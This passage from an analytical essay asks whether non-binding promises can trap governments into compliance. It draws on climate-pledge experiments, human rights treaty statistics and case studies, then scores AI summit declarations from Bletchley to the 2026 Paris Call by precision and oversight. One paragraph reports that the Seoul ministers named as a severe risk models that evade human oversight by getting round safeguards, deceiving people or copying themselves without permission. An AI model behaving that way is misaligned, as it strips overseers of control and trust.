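The 10 percent pledge reduced support for the 25 percent cut over the smaller one from 36 to 28 percent, apparently because people now saw 10 percent as good enough. This result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to start with a weak text and build on it, since a modest promise can protect a government from demands for more.

These are large effects for a promise without penalties. Tingley and Tomz even told some participants that the agreement had none, and this made no difference. But they also reminded participants of the pledge and told them which policies would violate it, which a government's critics would otherwise have to do. Many real voters have never heard of the international texts their governments endorse. The pledge also contained a number, so there was no argument about whether a policy met it. And participants were choosing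 policies, not deciding whether to vote against a politician.

The same researchers tested the effect of foreign criticism in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022). All 2,884 Americans in the main experiment read that their country had pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent. The researchers varied what the government then did, and whether "many countries" said that the United States should be ashamed. When the government cut emissions by only 5 percent, foreign criticism reduced approval from 64 to 42 percent. Criticism made almost no difference when the government kept its promise in full or when it did nothing, which only 17 percent approved of anyway. Because everyone read about a pledge, the experiment cannot show how much of the disapproval came from the broken promise itself. Tingley and Tomz note that criticism might have had less effect if they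 had asked about particular politicians.

Criticism may work less well on a government that has promised nothing, because critics have no earlier promise to point to. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* describes an experiment in which praise from other countries increased people's support for joining a hypothetical ban on explosive weapons, and shaming did not. The result fits this idea, but the comparison is loose because the experiment was about weapons rather than AI.

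### How governments answer

A government under pressure can reinterpret the norm. Soviet diplomats argued that non-intervention came before human rights, so other countries had no business discussing Soviet prisoners. In the enlargement debate, reluctant members said that admitting new countries might weaken the Union, which they were also supposed to protect. Schimmelfennig replies that such arguments are harder to make when the standard is clear, and that a government loses credibility if it uses a principle only when convenient. The argument about weakening the Union also failed against Germany and the Commission, because both had always wanted a larger and stronger Union. Schimmelfennig's reply works for clear standards, but if a text is vague, a government may be able to choose a meaning that suits it without contradicting anything it has said.

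A government can also claim that it has already done what it promised. The Soviet government said that it protected human rights by guaranteeing work and housing. If such a claim is true, the government is following the norm and the criticism fails. In the shaming experiment, people largely ignored criticism of a government that had kept its pledge by meeting a numerical target. Without such a target, critics need an agreed list of what counts as compliance, or an independent body that can judge it, before they can show that the claim is false.

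Finally, a government can respond to criticism by accusing its critics. Soviet delegates answered questions about dissidents by talking about unemployment and racial discrimination in the United States. This can damage a critic's credibility, but a government that criticises another country's record has more trouble insisting that its own is nobody else's business.

The climate evidence suggests that telling foreign critics to stop meddling has only a modest effect on public opinion. In Tingley and Tomz's experiment, this response from the American government shrank the loss of approval for a partial cut only from 22 points to 16. An apology with a promise to do more reduced it to 8, so a government can also escape much of the pressure by making another promise. An article in New Security Beat similarly concludes that leaders may get citizens to doubt the motives of foreign climate critics,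 but will probably struggle to turn those doubts into popular defiance. Pointing to other countries' failures may not help much either. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed about 3,000 people each in China and the United States and found that learning of such failures was unlikely to weaken support for the agreement. Defiance could be more popular on subjects where critics threaten something that people consider part of their national identity.

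### A test for entrapment

A government may act on a promise without having been trapped by it, so a case should count as entrapment only if four conditions hold: critics quote the government's words against it, the government answers within their terms, it takes a step it had reason to avoid, and no other cause explains that step better.

It matters whether critics quoted the declaration to the government, because if they didn't, its words may have played no part in what the government did. A critic who demands safety tests because they are sensible could make the same argument to a government that had signed nothing. The critic should also have quoted the declaration before the government acted, and demanded something like the step it took.

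A government shows that it feels some need to be consistent when it answers a critic within the terms of its promise, for example by saying that it already complies or that the promise does not cover the case. A government that ignores the critic or openly abandons the promise has escaped the trap. Silence is hard to classify. Schimmelfennig treats it as a sign of success, but officials are also silent when they have not noticed the criticism or do not care, so silence alone should not count as success.

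The step must require a sacrifice, because a government can keep making easy statements for years. Spending money, accepting a new legal duty, quarrelling with a powerful industry or giving up a military advantage would count, but making another declaration would not. France's 1991 treaties with the Eastern countries would not qualify, while the decision to open negotiations in 1998 comes much closer.

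Ruling out rival causes is the hardest condition to meet. One rival is sincere agreement. A government may act because it believes in the standard, and would have done so without any criticism. Earlier budgets, draft laws and internal papers can help test for this, especially if they show that officials planned the step before anyone quoted the promise, or resisted it until someone did. Critics may also have changed the officials' minds, in which case the words had an effect through persuasion rather than entrapment.

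Self-interest could also explain why a government kept a promise if doing so brought it money, trade or influence. The Soviet concessions at Vienna are a doubtful case because Gorbachev needed better relations with the West. If governments with similar interests but no such promise took the same step at about the same time, the promise probably added little.

A shock can push a government to act and also give its critics a larger audience, so the two causes are hard to separate. Ukraine applied to join the European Union five days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022. *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, describes how President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appealed to the Union's own values to overcome resistance. The Union made Ukraine a candidate that June. Its leaders may have felt bound by what they had long said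 about Europe, or the war may have changed their view of their own security. A serious accident with an AI model would create the same difficulty. To credit an earlier declaration with the rules that followed, one would want to see that signatories went further than equally alarmed non-signatories, and did so after critics at home had quoted the declaration to them.

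## What the human rights record shows: compliance or empty promises

A well-documented case can show that one government came to act on its own words, but not how often that happens. To find out how often, researchers have to compare many countries, including those where nothing changed. Risse and Börzel note that case studies of human rights have tended to reach more hopeful conclusions than statistical studies. Nearly all the statistical work is about treaties, because a ratification has a date and there are usually some states that have not ratified, which allows a comparison. This work therefore tests a stronger kind of promise than an AI declaration.

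### Two studies that found little benefit

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, assembled nearly forty years of records from 166 countries on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records, but they might have had them without ratifying. To test this, Hathaway predicted each country's conduct from its wealth, level of democracy, wars, population, dependence on aid and record in the previous year, among other things, and checked whether the number of years since ratification improved the prediction. In most of her analyses, she also added a separate term for each country to account for its permanent differences from the others.

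The table gives her results for the worldwide treaties. "Better" and "worse" mean better or worse than predicted, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Full democracies are countries that score 10 on a ten-point scale, except in the genocide row, which includes scores from 8 to 10.

| Treaty and conduct | All countries | Full democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention: genocide | Worse | Better |
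| Convention against Torture: torture | No clear difference | Worse |
| Article 21 of that convention (complaints by other states): torture | No clear difference | Worse |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: fair trials | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: civil liberties | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Optional Protocol to the covenant (complaints by individuals): fair trials | No clear difference | No clear difference |
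| Optional Protocol to the covenant: civil liberties | No clear difference | Better |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women: share of men in parliament | No clear difference | Better |

Hathaway's article usually found no detectable link between ratifying a treaty and abuse, although it is often remembered for suggesting that treaties can make abuse worse. Across all countries, ratification was associated with significantly more torture only when she removed the country terms. This suggests that the association came mainly from differences between countries that ratify and those that do not, rather than from changes after ratification. The results for regional treaties were worse. Members of the American torture convention had more recorded torture than predicted, with or without the country terms, and ratifiers of the European Convention on Human Rights had more unfair trials. Two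 favourable regional results disappeared when Hathaway altered the model, as did most of the encouraging results for full democracies when she included moderately democratic countries.

Hathaway explained the pattern by arguing that states ratify treaties partly to show others where they stand. If foreign governments reward a state for its stated position and hardly check what it does, the state can collect the reward without changing its behavior. Ratifying may even reduce the pressure for expensive reforms. But she also thought treaties might help over the long run by creating public commitments that activists could cite, which is close to what the spiral model predicts.

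Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state, using data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and six United Nations treaties. Each state received a yearly score from 1 (terror against the whole population) to 5 (rare repression), based mainly on the US State Department's annual reports and secondarily on Amnesty International's. States that had ratified more treaties scored worse. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six by 1992, and its reported violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that some governments use ratification as a shield, but say they cannot distinguish this from cases in which repression was already getting worse and the treaty failed to stop it.

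They also found that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better scores. They call the combination a "paradox of empty promises" because governments ratify without meaning it, but in doing so help to make human rights a worldwide standard that activists can use against them. The link between membership and better scores supports the spiral model, but less strongly than it seems to. A government that imprisons activists will have fewer citizens in international organisations, so membership may be partly a result of tolerance rather than a cause of it.

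The negative finding is also fragile. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui added a term for each year to account for changes that affected all states at once, the estimated effect of the treaties shrank from −0.069 to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant. That version also left out each state's record in the previous year, so the year terms may not explain the whole difference.

### Who ratifies, and who keeps the records

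Because governments choose whether to ratify, any comparison between those that do and those that don't is unreliable. A government that never tortures anyone may ratify because it would not have to change its conduct, which makes the treaty look effective. If governments under attack for torture ratify to quiet their critics, the treaty looks useless or harmful. Controlling for wealth or democracy helps only if those variables capture the reasons for ratifying. A better method would use a factor that affects ratification but has no other connection with human rights conduct. Hathaway looked for such a factor and found none.

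In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu used each state's decisions on many other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join a given one, then compared states with similar inclinations. In this comparison, the women's rights convention appeared to improve women's rights, but he found no significant effect for the torture convention or the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* treats ratifying and complying as a joint decision, since a government with effective domestic courts knows that ratification could have serious consequences and may stay out unless it means to comply.

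Comparing a treaty's members with non-members also has limits. By 2001 the Convention on the Rights of the Child had 191 parties, so there were almost no non-members left to compare them with. And if a treaty raises standards everywhere, non-members will improve along with members, and comparing the two groups will show no effect. Hathaway conceded that her method could not rule this out.

The most damaging objection to the early results came from Christopher Fariss, who argued in 2014 that the monitors behind the records had become stricter. They looked harder for abuse, in more places, and counted more kinds of act as abuse. Suppose that police in some country tortured 1,000 people in 1985 and monitors heard of 100 of them, while in 2005 police tortured 600 and monitors heard of 300. Reported torture would have tripled, although actual torture had fallen by 40 percent. If the country had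 ratified the torture convention in between, the treaty would seem to have failed.

Fariss combined scores based on the annual reports with records of events such as mass killings, which researchers correct as new evidence appears. His statistical model let the standard behind the annual scores change over time but held the standard for the event records constant. On the corrected measure, respect for human rights had improved, and states that had ratified the torture convention scored higher than others. He extended the result to other United Nations treaties in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017).

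Hathaway had considered reporting bias, and noticed that the State Department was, if anything, lenient towards a country just after it ratified. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had also considered it. They compared reports on 15 countries from three years before ratification of the torture convention to three years after, and found no consistent increase in the space given to torture. These checks could detect a jump around the date of ratification, but they would miss the slow tightening of reporting standards for all countries over decades that Fariss had in mind.

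David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged Fariss's correction in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, reran his model and got the same upward trend. They concluded that the improvement came from the decline of mass killing. Fariss disputed this in a reply. *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (2023), by Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park, supports him on one point. They analysed the language of the reports and ran an experiment on the people who score them, and found that monitoring and reporting had changed over time but scoring had not. Reporting standards can also loosen again. In August 2025 the State Department published much shorter country reports, with whole subjects removed. Without an adjustment, scores based on them will make some governments appear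 to have suddenly improved.

Researchers can no longer safely say that ratification is associated with worse conduct. Concluding that ratification causes better conduct would be just as rash, and Fariss did not do so. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, he suggests that governments that respect rights may be more likely to ratify, that the treaty may have some effect, or both.

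### Where ratification helps

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons asked where a human rights treaty could be expected to work, rather than looking for a single average effect. Her starting point was that foreign governments enforce these treaties poorly. A country that breaks a trade agreement injures its partners, who can retaliate. Torturing its own citizens does them no direct harm, and they often want the country's trade or military help. The people a human rights treaty protects therefore have the strongest reason to enforce it.

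Whether people campaign for the rights in a treaty depends on how much they would gain and how likely they are to succeed. In a stable dictatorship, they would gain a great deal but have little chance of success. In a stable democracy, they could probably win but already have most of what the treaty offers. If, to use invented numbers, the gain is 0.9 and the chance of success is 0.1 in the dictatorship, and the reverse in the democracy, the expected benefit of a campaign is 0.09 in both. If both numbers are 0.5, it is 0.25. Simmons therefore expected treaties to matter most in the countries in between, with partial or recent democracy. She found this pattern for several rights, including freedom from torture.

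In her account, ratification helps in such countries through litigation and mobilisation, much as in the spiral model, and also by putting an issue on the government's agenda, because someone has to decide whether to ratify and what to change. Israel, one of her case studies, ratified the torture convention in 1991, and human rights lawyers petitioned against the security service's methods. In 1999 the Supreme Court prohibited violent shaking and several other interrogation methods. But the judges relied largely on the fact that Israeli law did not authorise these methods, so it is hard to say how much the convention added.

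Some rules also suit this kind of enforcement better than others, partly because some violations, such as a beating in a police cell, are harder to prove. Risse and Börzel cite Simmons's finding that governments complied more with the norm against the death penalty, because the state itself carries out executions and anyone can see whether they have stopped.

Foreign shaming has a more doubtful record. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments publicly criticized for abuses often improved political rights but continued or increased political terror. Some may have lacked control over their security forces, and others may have agreed to hold an election but used violence to win it. This fits Risse and Sikkink's view that foreign criticism alone is seldom enough.

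Simmons and Hathaway seem to disagree about democracies, but part of the disagreement disappears if one separates how well a country behaves from how much a treaty changes its behaviour. Full democracies behave better on average, and Risse and Börzel cite Simmons's chapter *From ratification to compliance* in the 2013 volume for the finding that democracies are much more likely to comply. A treaty can still have its largest effect in a half-democratic country with a worse record. Hathaway's favourable results for full democracies remain hard to reconcile with Simmons's account, but there were only three such results, and the torture results pointed in the opposite direction.

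### Why repressive governments ratify

Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, found that governments with very bad human rights records sign and ratify human rights treaties at about the same rate as governments with good ones. They regard this as an easy way to show respect for world norms. Hathaway pointed out in the *Wilson Quarterly* that Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey had all ratified the torture convention despite well-documented abuses.

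Researchers looked for rewards in the form of aid, economic agreements and public praise after governments ratified four prominent treaties, and found almost none. There is therefore little evidence for the common assumption that foreigners reward empty promises. Officials may still have ratified because they hoped for rewards, or because they wanted to avoid being among the last to stay out.

Other researchers have looked for the explanation in domestic politics. James Vreeland, in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), found that dictatorships with several political parties were more likely to join the torture convention than those with one party or none, and also tortured more. He argues that where opposition is possible, more people do things the regime tortures people for, and the opposition can also press the ruler for a gesture such as joining the convention. If he is right,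 ratification and torture occur together because they share a cause.

James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff offered a darker theory in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011). The convention requires its members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory. Joining therefore makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator who keeps torturing, because he could face trial abroad. A ruler who was thinking of stepping down would not take that risk. When the opposition sees a dictator take it, they conclude that he will do whatever is necessary to stay, and they give up. Hollyer and Rosendorff predicted that heavy torturers would be more likely to sign, and that those who signed would last longer in office and face less opposition. Their data supported these predictions. But rulers who expect to stay in power for a long time may also sign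 for different reasons, and the data cannot easily separate the two explanations.

A commitment can later be used against the leader who made it, as the theory requires. Pinochet's government ratified the UN Convention against Torture, probably without his expecting it to be used against him. After his arrest in London, the House of Lords ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. He spent about sixteen months in detention before the British government released him on grounds of ill health. A declaration could not have removed his immunity, because the judges needed a treaty that bound all three states.

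### Countries that stop halfway

Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in Tunisia in November 1987 and ratified the torture convention in September 1988. In the early 1990s his government imprisoned thousands of Islamists, and its police continued to torture prisoners until a popular uprising drove him out in January 2011. Ratification was a concession that led to no lasting improvement for more than 22 years. Tunisian human rights groups quoted the government's commitments throughout, but the uprising began after a street vendor set himself on fire over his treatment by local officials, and unemployment and corruption helped it spread. The 2014 constitution prohibited torture, but in July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.

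China has long been stuck partway through the spiral model. It ratified the torture convention in 1988. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, foreign governments began to propose resolutions criticizing China at the UN Commission on Human Rights. In 1991 the Chinese government published a white paper that accepted the language of human rights but gave priority to subsistence. In early 1998 the members of the European Union decided not to sponsor another resolution, and that October China signed the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The timing fits a tactical concession. A quarter of a century later China had still not ratified the covenant, although it had ratified the companion covenant on economic and social rights in 2001 and written respect for human rights into its constitution in 2004.

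The spiral stalled partly because domestic pressure never grew strong enough. Chinese lawyers began to use the state's own laws to defend dissidents and religious believers, much as the model predicts. But in July 2015 the police detained or questioned about 300 lawyers and activists, and several received long prison sentences. Foreign diplomacy did little to replace the pressure they had applied. In *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China* (2014), Katrin Kinzelbach studied the confidential talks between European and Chinese officials from 1995 to 2010 and concluded that they had achieved very little.

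The other reason is that states can influence the norms themselves and the bodies that enforce them. *Human rights, transnational actors and the Chinese government* concludes that the model describes how norms affect a state but does not account for this influence in the other direction. Events since 2003, where that study stops, support this conclusion and suggest that a government with enough allies can keep its promises on paper while preventing others from discussing them. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. That October the Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on the report.

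### The United States and torture

*The United States and Torture* (Sikkink, 2013) applied the spiral model to a country that should already have completed all its phases. The United States had ratified the torture convention in 1994 and made torture abroad a federal crime. After the attacks of September 2001, the government wanted to use harsher methods on prisoners. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The Central Intelligence Agency waterboarded three prisoners in 2002 and 2003.

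American officials never claimed a right to torture, but they redefined the word in legal opinions that protected the interrogators and made the programme possible. Judged by conduct, a norm that changes only the vocabulary has failed. A defender of the spiral model can still take the opinions as a sign that the norm influenced officials, who otherwise would not have needed them. Risse and Börzel describe the episode in terms of social power: the administration managed for a time to establish a rival argument that the ban on torture did not apply universally.

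The reversal came mostly from within the country, where reporters, judges and voters could act without fear of prison. In April 2004 the press published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and that June, after the 2002 memorandum leaked, the Justice Department withdrew it. Congress prohibited cruel treatment of prisoners in December 2005. In June 2006 the Supreme Court held that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda, and in January 2009 President Barack Obama limited all interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. Congress wrote that limit into law in 2015. Obama's order came about six and a half years after the memorandum, which is fast compared with Chile or Tunisia.

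Two facts count against a more optimistic reading. The agency had stopped waterboarding in 2003, before the public knew of it, so exposure cannot explain why it stopped. In 2012 the Justice Department closed its last investigations into the agency's treatment of prisoners without bringing charges. Nobody was legally punished for designing or approving the programme, and a later president who wanted to revive it would have that precedent.

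### How often, how long, and with what kind of text

Nobody has measured what share of tactical concessions end in compliance. The eleven countries in the 1999 book cannot be used to estimate this share, because Risse, Ropp and Sikkink chose them for variety, not at random. The broadest recent evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), in which Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties of all kinds. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement provisions were the only design feature that seemed capable of making human rights, environmental and security treaties more effective.

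Together with the studies of ratification, this suggests that states rarely comply because of an earlier promise. Ratification usually makes no measurable difference in the years researchers examine. It helps more often where people can organise and go to court but do not yet have the right in question, and it rarely helps in a secure dictatorship.

When a concession does lead to compliance, it usually takes more than ten years. Chile needed about fourteen, from the first releases of prisoners in 1976 to an elected president in 1990. The Soviet Union needed eleven to thirteen after Helsinki. By that measure, it would be unfair to call the AI texts of 2023 a failure before the mid-2030s. But mobilisation should appear much earlier than compliance. Soviet citizens founded their first Helsinki monitoring group nine months after the signing, at great personal risk. If no comparable effort has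 formed around an AI declaration after three years, in countries where organising one would be safe, that is already evidence against reading the signatures as tactical concessions.

There is much less evidence on declarations, and statistics can add little to it. Nearly every state accepts the Universal Declaration, so researchers cannot compare those that do with those that do not. Audrey Comstock's *Committed to Rights* (2021) comes closest to such a comparison. It finds that the different acts by which states commit to United Nations treaties, including signature before ratification, lead to different degrees of compliance. This suggests that a promise short of full legal obligation can matter. But unlike endorsing a declaration, signing a treaty usually starts a process that leads to a vote in parliament and a binding rule.

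Of Simmons's three routes, litigation is largely unavailable for a declaration. A declaration probably also affects the agenda less than a treaty does, because no legislature has to debate the text. Mobilisation is still possible, and Hoffman and colleagues offer some support for it: they found that the treaties that worked did so more through socialization and norms than through slow legal processes. Hathaway argues, however, that making an easy promise relieves the pressure for a harder change. This should apply more strongly to declarations, which are easier to make than treaties and which hardly anyone monitors. Helsinki partly avoided that problem because its signatories had agreed to meet again and answer for what they had done.

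## What the AI texts commit governments to

The Helsinki monitors could name a prisoner and point to the principle his jailers had ignored. To use an AI declaration in the same way, a critic needs a commitment definite enough for a government to break. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, compares international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how firmly a rule binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much power the parties give a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. The scales are independent, so states can write a vague treaty or a precise declaration.

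All the AI texts are near the bottom of the obligation scale, so they differ more in precision and delegation. A critic can judge precision by asking who must act, what they must do and by when, and delegation by asking who checks. The table applies these four questions to the most specific promise in each text. Under "who", "partly" means that all the signatories share the task and no single one is accountable for it. Under "what", it means that very different acts would satisfy the wording. The scores are rough judgments, and the state counts exclude the European Union and other organisations.

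| Text and date | States | US, China, UK | Most specific promise | Who | What | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1–2 November 2023 | 29 | Yes, yes, yes | Support an international research network on frontier AI safety | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Resolution 78/265, 21 March 2024 | No vote | No vote | Stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Yes | Partly | No | No |
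| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 | Yes, no, yes | Support the creation or expansion of AI safety institutes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 | Yes, no, yes | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resolution 78/311, 1 July 2024 | No vote | No vote | UN Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties with AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
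| 2025 Paris Statement, 10–11 February 2025 | 61 | No, yes, no | Set up an observatory on AI's energy use | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025 | No vote | No vote | Create a scientific panel and hold a yearly dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 19 February 2026 | 90 | Yes, yes, yes | Continue cooperating around voluntary platforms | Partly | No | No | No |
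| 2026 Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 | No, no, no | Share reports of serious safety incidents | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| 2026 Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 9 | No, no, yes | Offer whistleblowers a confidential channel | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The totals vary by source and date. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 endorsements, including those from international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that three more countries had raised the total to 91 by 24 February. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names, including the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. An older copy, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 states. For the 2025 Paris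 Statement, The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gave 58 on the closing day, while the French presidency's list has 61. The count of nine states for the 2026 Paris Call comes from the list Government.nl published on 10 November.

The General Assembly adopted all three resolutions without a vote, so sponsorship is a better sign of support than adoption. The March 2024 draft of resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), had 55 sponsors, led by the United States and not including China. When the Assembly adopted it ten days later, UN News (2024) counted more than 120 backers. China led resolution 78/311, which had over 140 sponsors and US support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

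### How firmly governments spoke

In the New Delhi declaration, governments mostly "take note" or "recognize". The short text uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. A government can take note of a voluntary platform and then ignore it without contradicting itself. The ministers at Seoul went a little further. They recognised that they had a role in managing the risks and wrote that they "plan to" take certain steps, though they could still change those plans. The General Assembly "calls upon" states in a few places and otherwise "encourages" them, often "where appropriate". The 2026 Paris Call is the only one of these texts in which leaders repeatedly "commit".

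The Paris Call is still not a treaty. Nine companies signed it alongside the nine governments, and a company cannot be a party to a treaty between states. The Dutch foreign ministry files it as a diplomatic statement. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) is more explicit about the 2025 Paris Statement, labelling it a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). It also records that every delegation had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

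A stronger verb still matters politically, because voters who hear that their prime minister "committed" to something probably won't care that the document isn't legally binding.

### Who must act

At Bletchley, governments assigned most of the work collectively. Their agenda was to identify risks of shared concern and to build "respective risk-based policies", supported by evaluation metrics, testing tools and public research. "Respective" means that each government has a task, but they immediately added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. They said that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

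*The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Bletchley Declaration as a call on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. That overstates the text, which mentions testing but does not say that anyone must submit a model to anyone else. An official could refute a critic who relied on this summary by citing the original. The cooperation on testing was in a separate document, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which ten governments, the European Union and ten companies supported, but China did not. The same ten governments and the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration six months later.

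The Seoul ministers placed more of the responsibility on their own governments. In the text reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions", and in promoting outside evaluation of dangerous models developed there. This matters for the United States, Britain and France, where companies build such models, but requires very little of Chile or Rwanda.

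The Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, assigns mandatory testing to companies, common standards and incident reports to governments and regional organisations, and the possible new institution to UN member states. The demand on companies is odd because a company can test its own models, but only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory for the whole industry. A critic could reasonably ask each of the twenty governments whether it has drafted such a law, although none promised to.

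In the 2026 Paris Call, developers made the most specific commitments. They agreed to disclose the known risks of their models and to install mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training. The UN General Assembly's clearest instructions are to UN officials. In resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), it asked the Secretary-General to report at the eightieth session on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI skills and infrastructure. A critic can check whether he did, but that won't show whether any government changed its behavior.

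The more exact the wording of a duty, the more likely it is to fall on someone other than the governments that agreed to it. That weakens the case for entrapment, because nobody can accuse a government of breaking a promise that a company or the Secretary-General was supposed to keep. Exceptions include the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds and the governments' own undertakings in the 2026 Paris Call.

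### What they must do

The Seoul Ministerial Statement describes the dangers of AI more fully than any of the other nine texts. Ministers described two kinds of severe risk. One is a model that could "meaningfully assist" people outside governments in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers did not say how much help counts as meaningful, or how often a model must evade its safeguards before the risk is severe. They planned to identify those thresholds later with companies, researchers and civil society. They did list factors for assessing risk, such as a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it.

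Resolution 78/265 comes closest to a prohibition. The Assembly called on all member states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. Civil society groups praised this sentence in particular in ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*. If a police force used face recognition to track a religious minority, a critic would have to show that the system cannot be operated lawfully or that its risks are "undue", and the government could answer that it had added safeguards. Courts and treaty bodies have been interpreting human rights law for decades, which would help the critic somewhat.

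However, the sentence covers only the use of a system, so a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in-house is probably outside it. The resolution also applies only to the non-military domain. A separate paragraph on evaluating and testing systems before deployment is closer to the concerns of the safety summits, but there the Assembly merely encouraged states to take effective measures "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities.

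The governments that endorsed the 2025 Paris Statement gave safety less prominence. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) quotes the priority of "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". A government that let anyone download a powerful model could claim to be serving openness, even if critics thought the release unsafe. The signatories also wanted to make AI sustainable and avoid market concentration. Their most concrete step was an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency.

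The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". In the nearest passage, on "secure and trusted" AI, governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of the rest concerns access to computing resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. Many developing countries regard these as the main issues, so the text has substance, but a critic concerned with dangerous models could cite almost nothing in it.

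By contrast, the leaders who signed the 2026 Paris Call made several promises that outsiders could check. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also committed to give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation, which would probably require new employment law in many countries. But officials can still withhold a finding by calling it sensitive, and the leaders wrote only that the repository "could" include test results and risk assessments.

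In the Paris Call, signatories committed to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. If a country has no such standards for frontier models, its government can keep this promise by doing nothing. A critic would need to argue that the leaders implied a duty to set standards. That reading is reasonable, since they also committed to build a common framework for evaluation, but a minister could dispute it.

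### By when, and who checks

The texts set few dates. At Bletchley, governments wrote only that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The Seoul ministers gave themselves until the summit in France. The General Assembly set a session for the Secretary-General's report, and in resolution 79/325 it created an annual dialogue and a 40-member panel with three-year terms, as Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* reported. Neither of the 2026 appeals sets a deadline, though the leaders behind the Call for Control said governments "must act now".

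No text gives anyone the task of checking what governments do. The Seoul statement of intent on safety science came closest, with leaders intending to "report progress" but not specifying to whom or how often. The independent evaluators in the Paris Call examine companies' models rather than governments' conduct. The new UN panel will assess research on AI, and a July 2025 General Assembly draft excluded military uses from both the panel's work and the UN dialogue. The Call for Control supported an institution able to "enable verification", but asked UN members only to explore the idea.

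The Belgrade and Madrid meetings served as reviews of the Helsinki Final Act. The AI summits could have played the same role, but reviewing earlier promises was not on their agenda, so a government could attend all four without having to account for what it had endorsed at the previous one. Each host also chose new themes. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to safety in 2024, and French officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at their summit.

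### Two clauses compared

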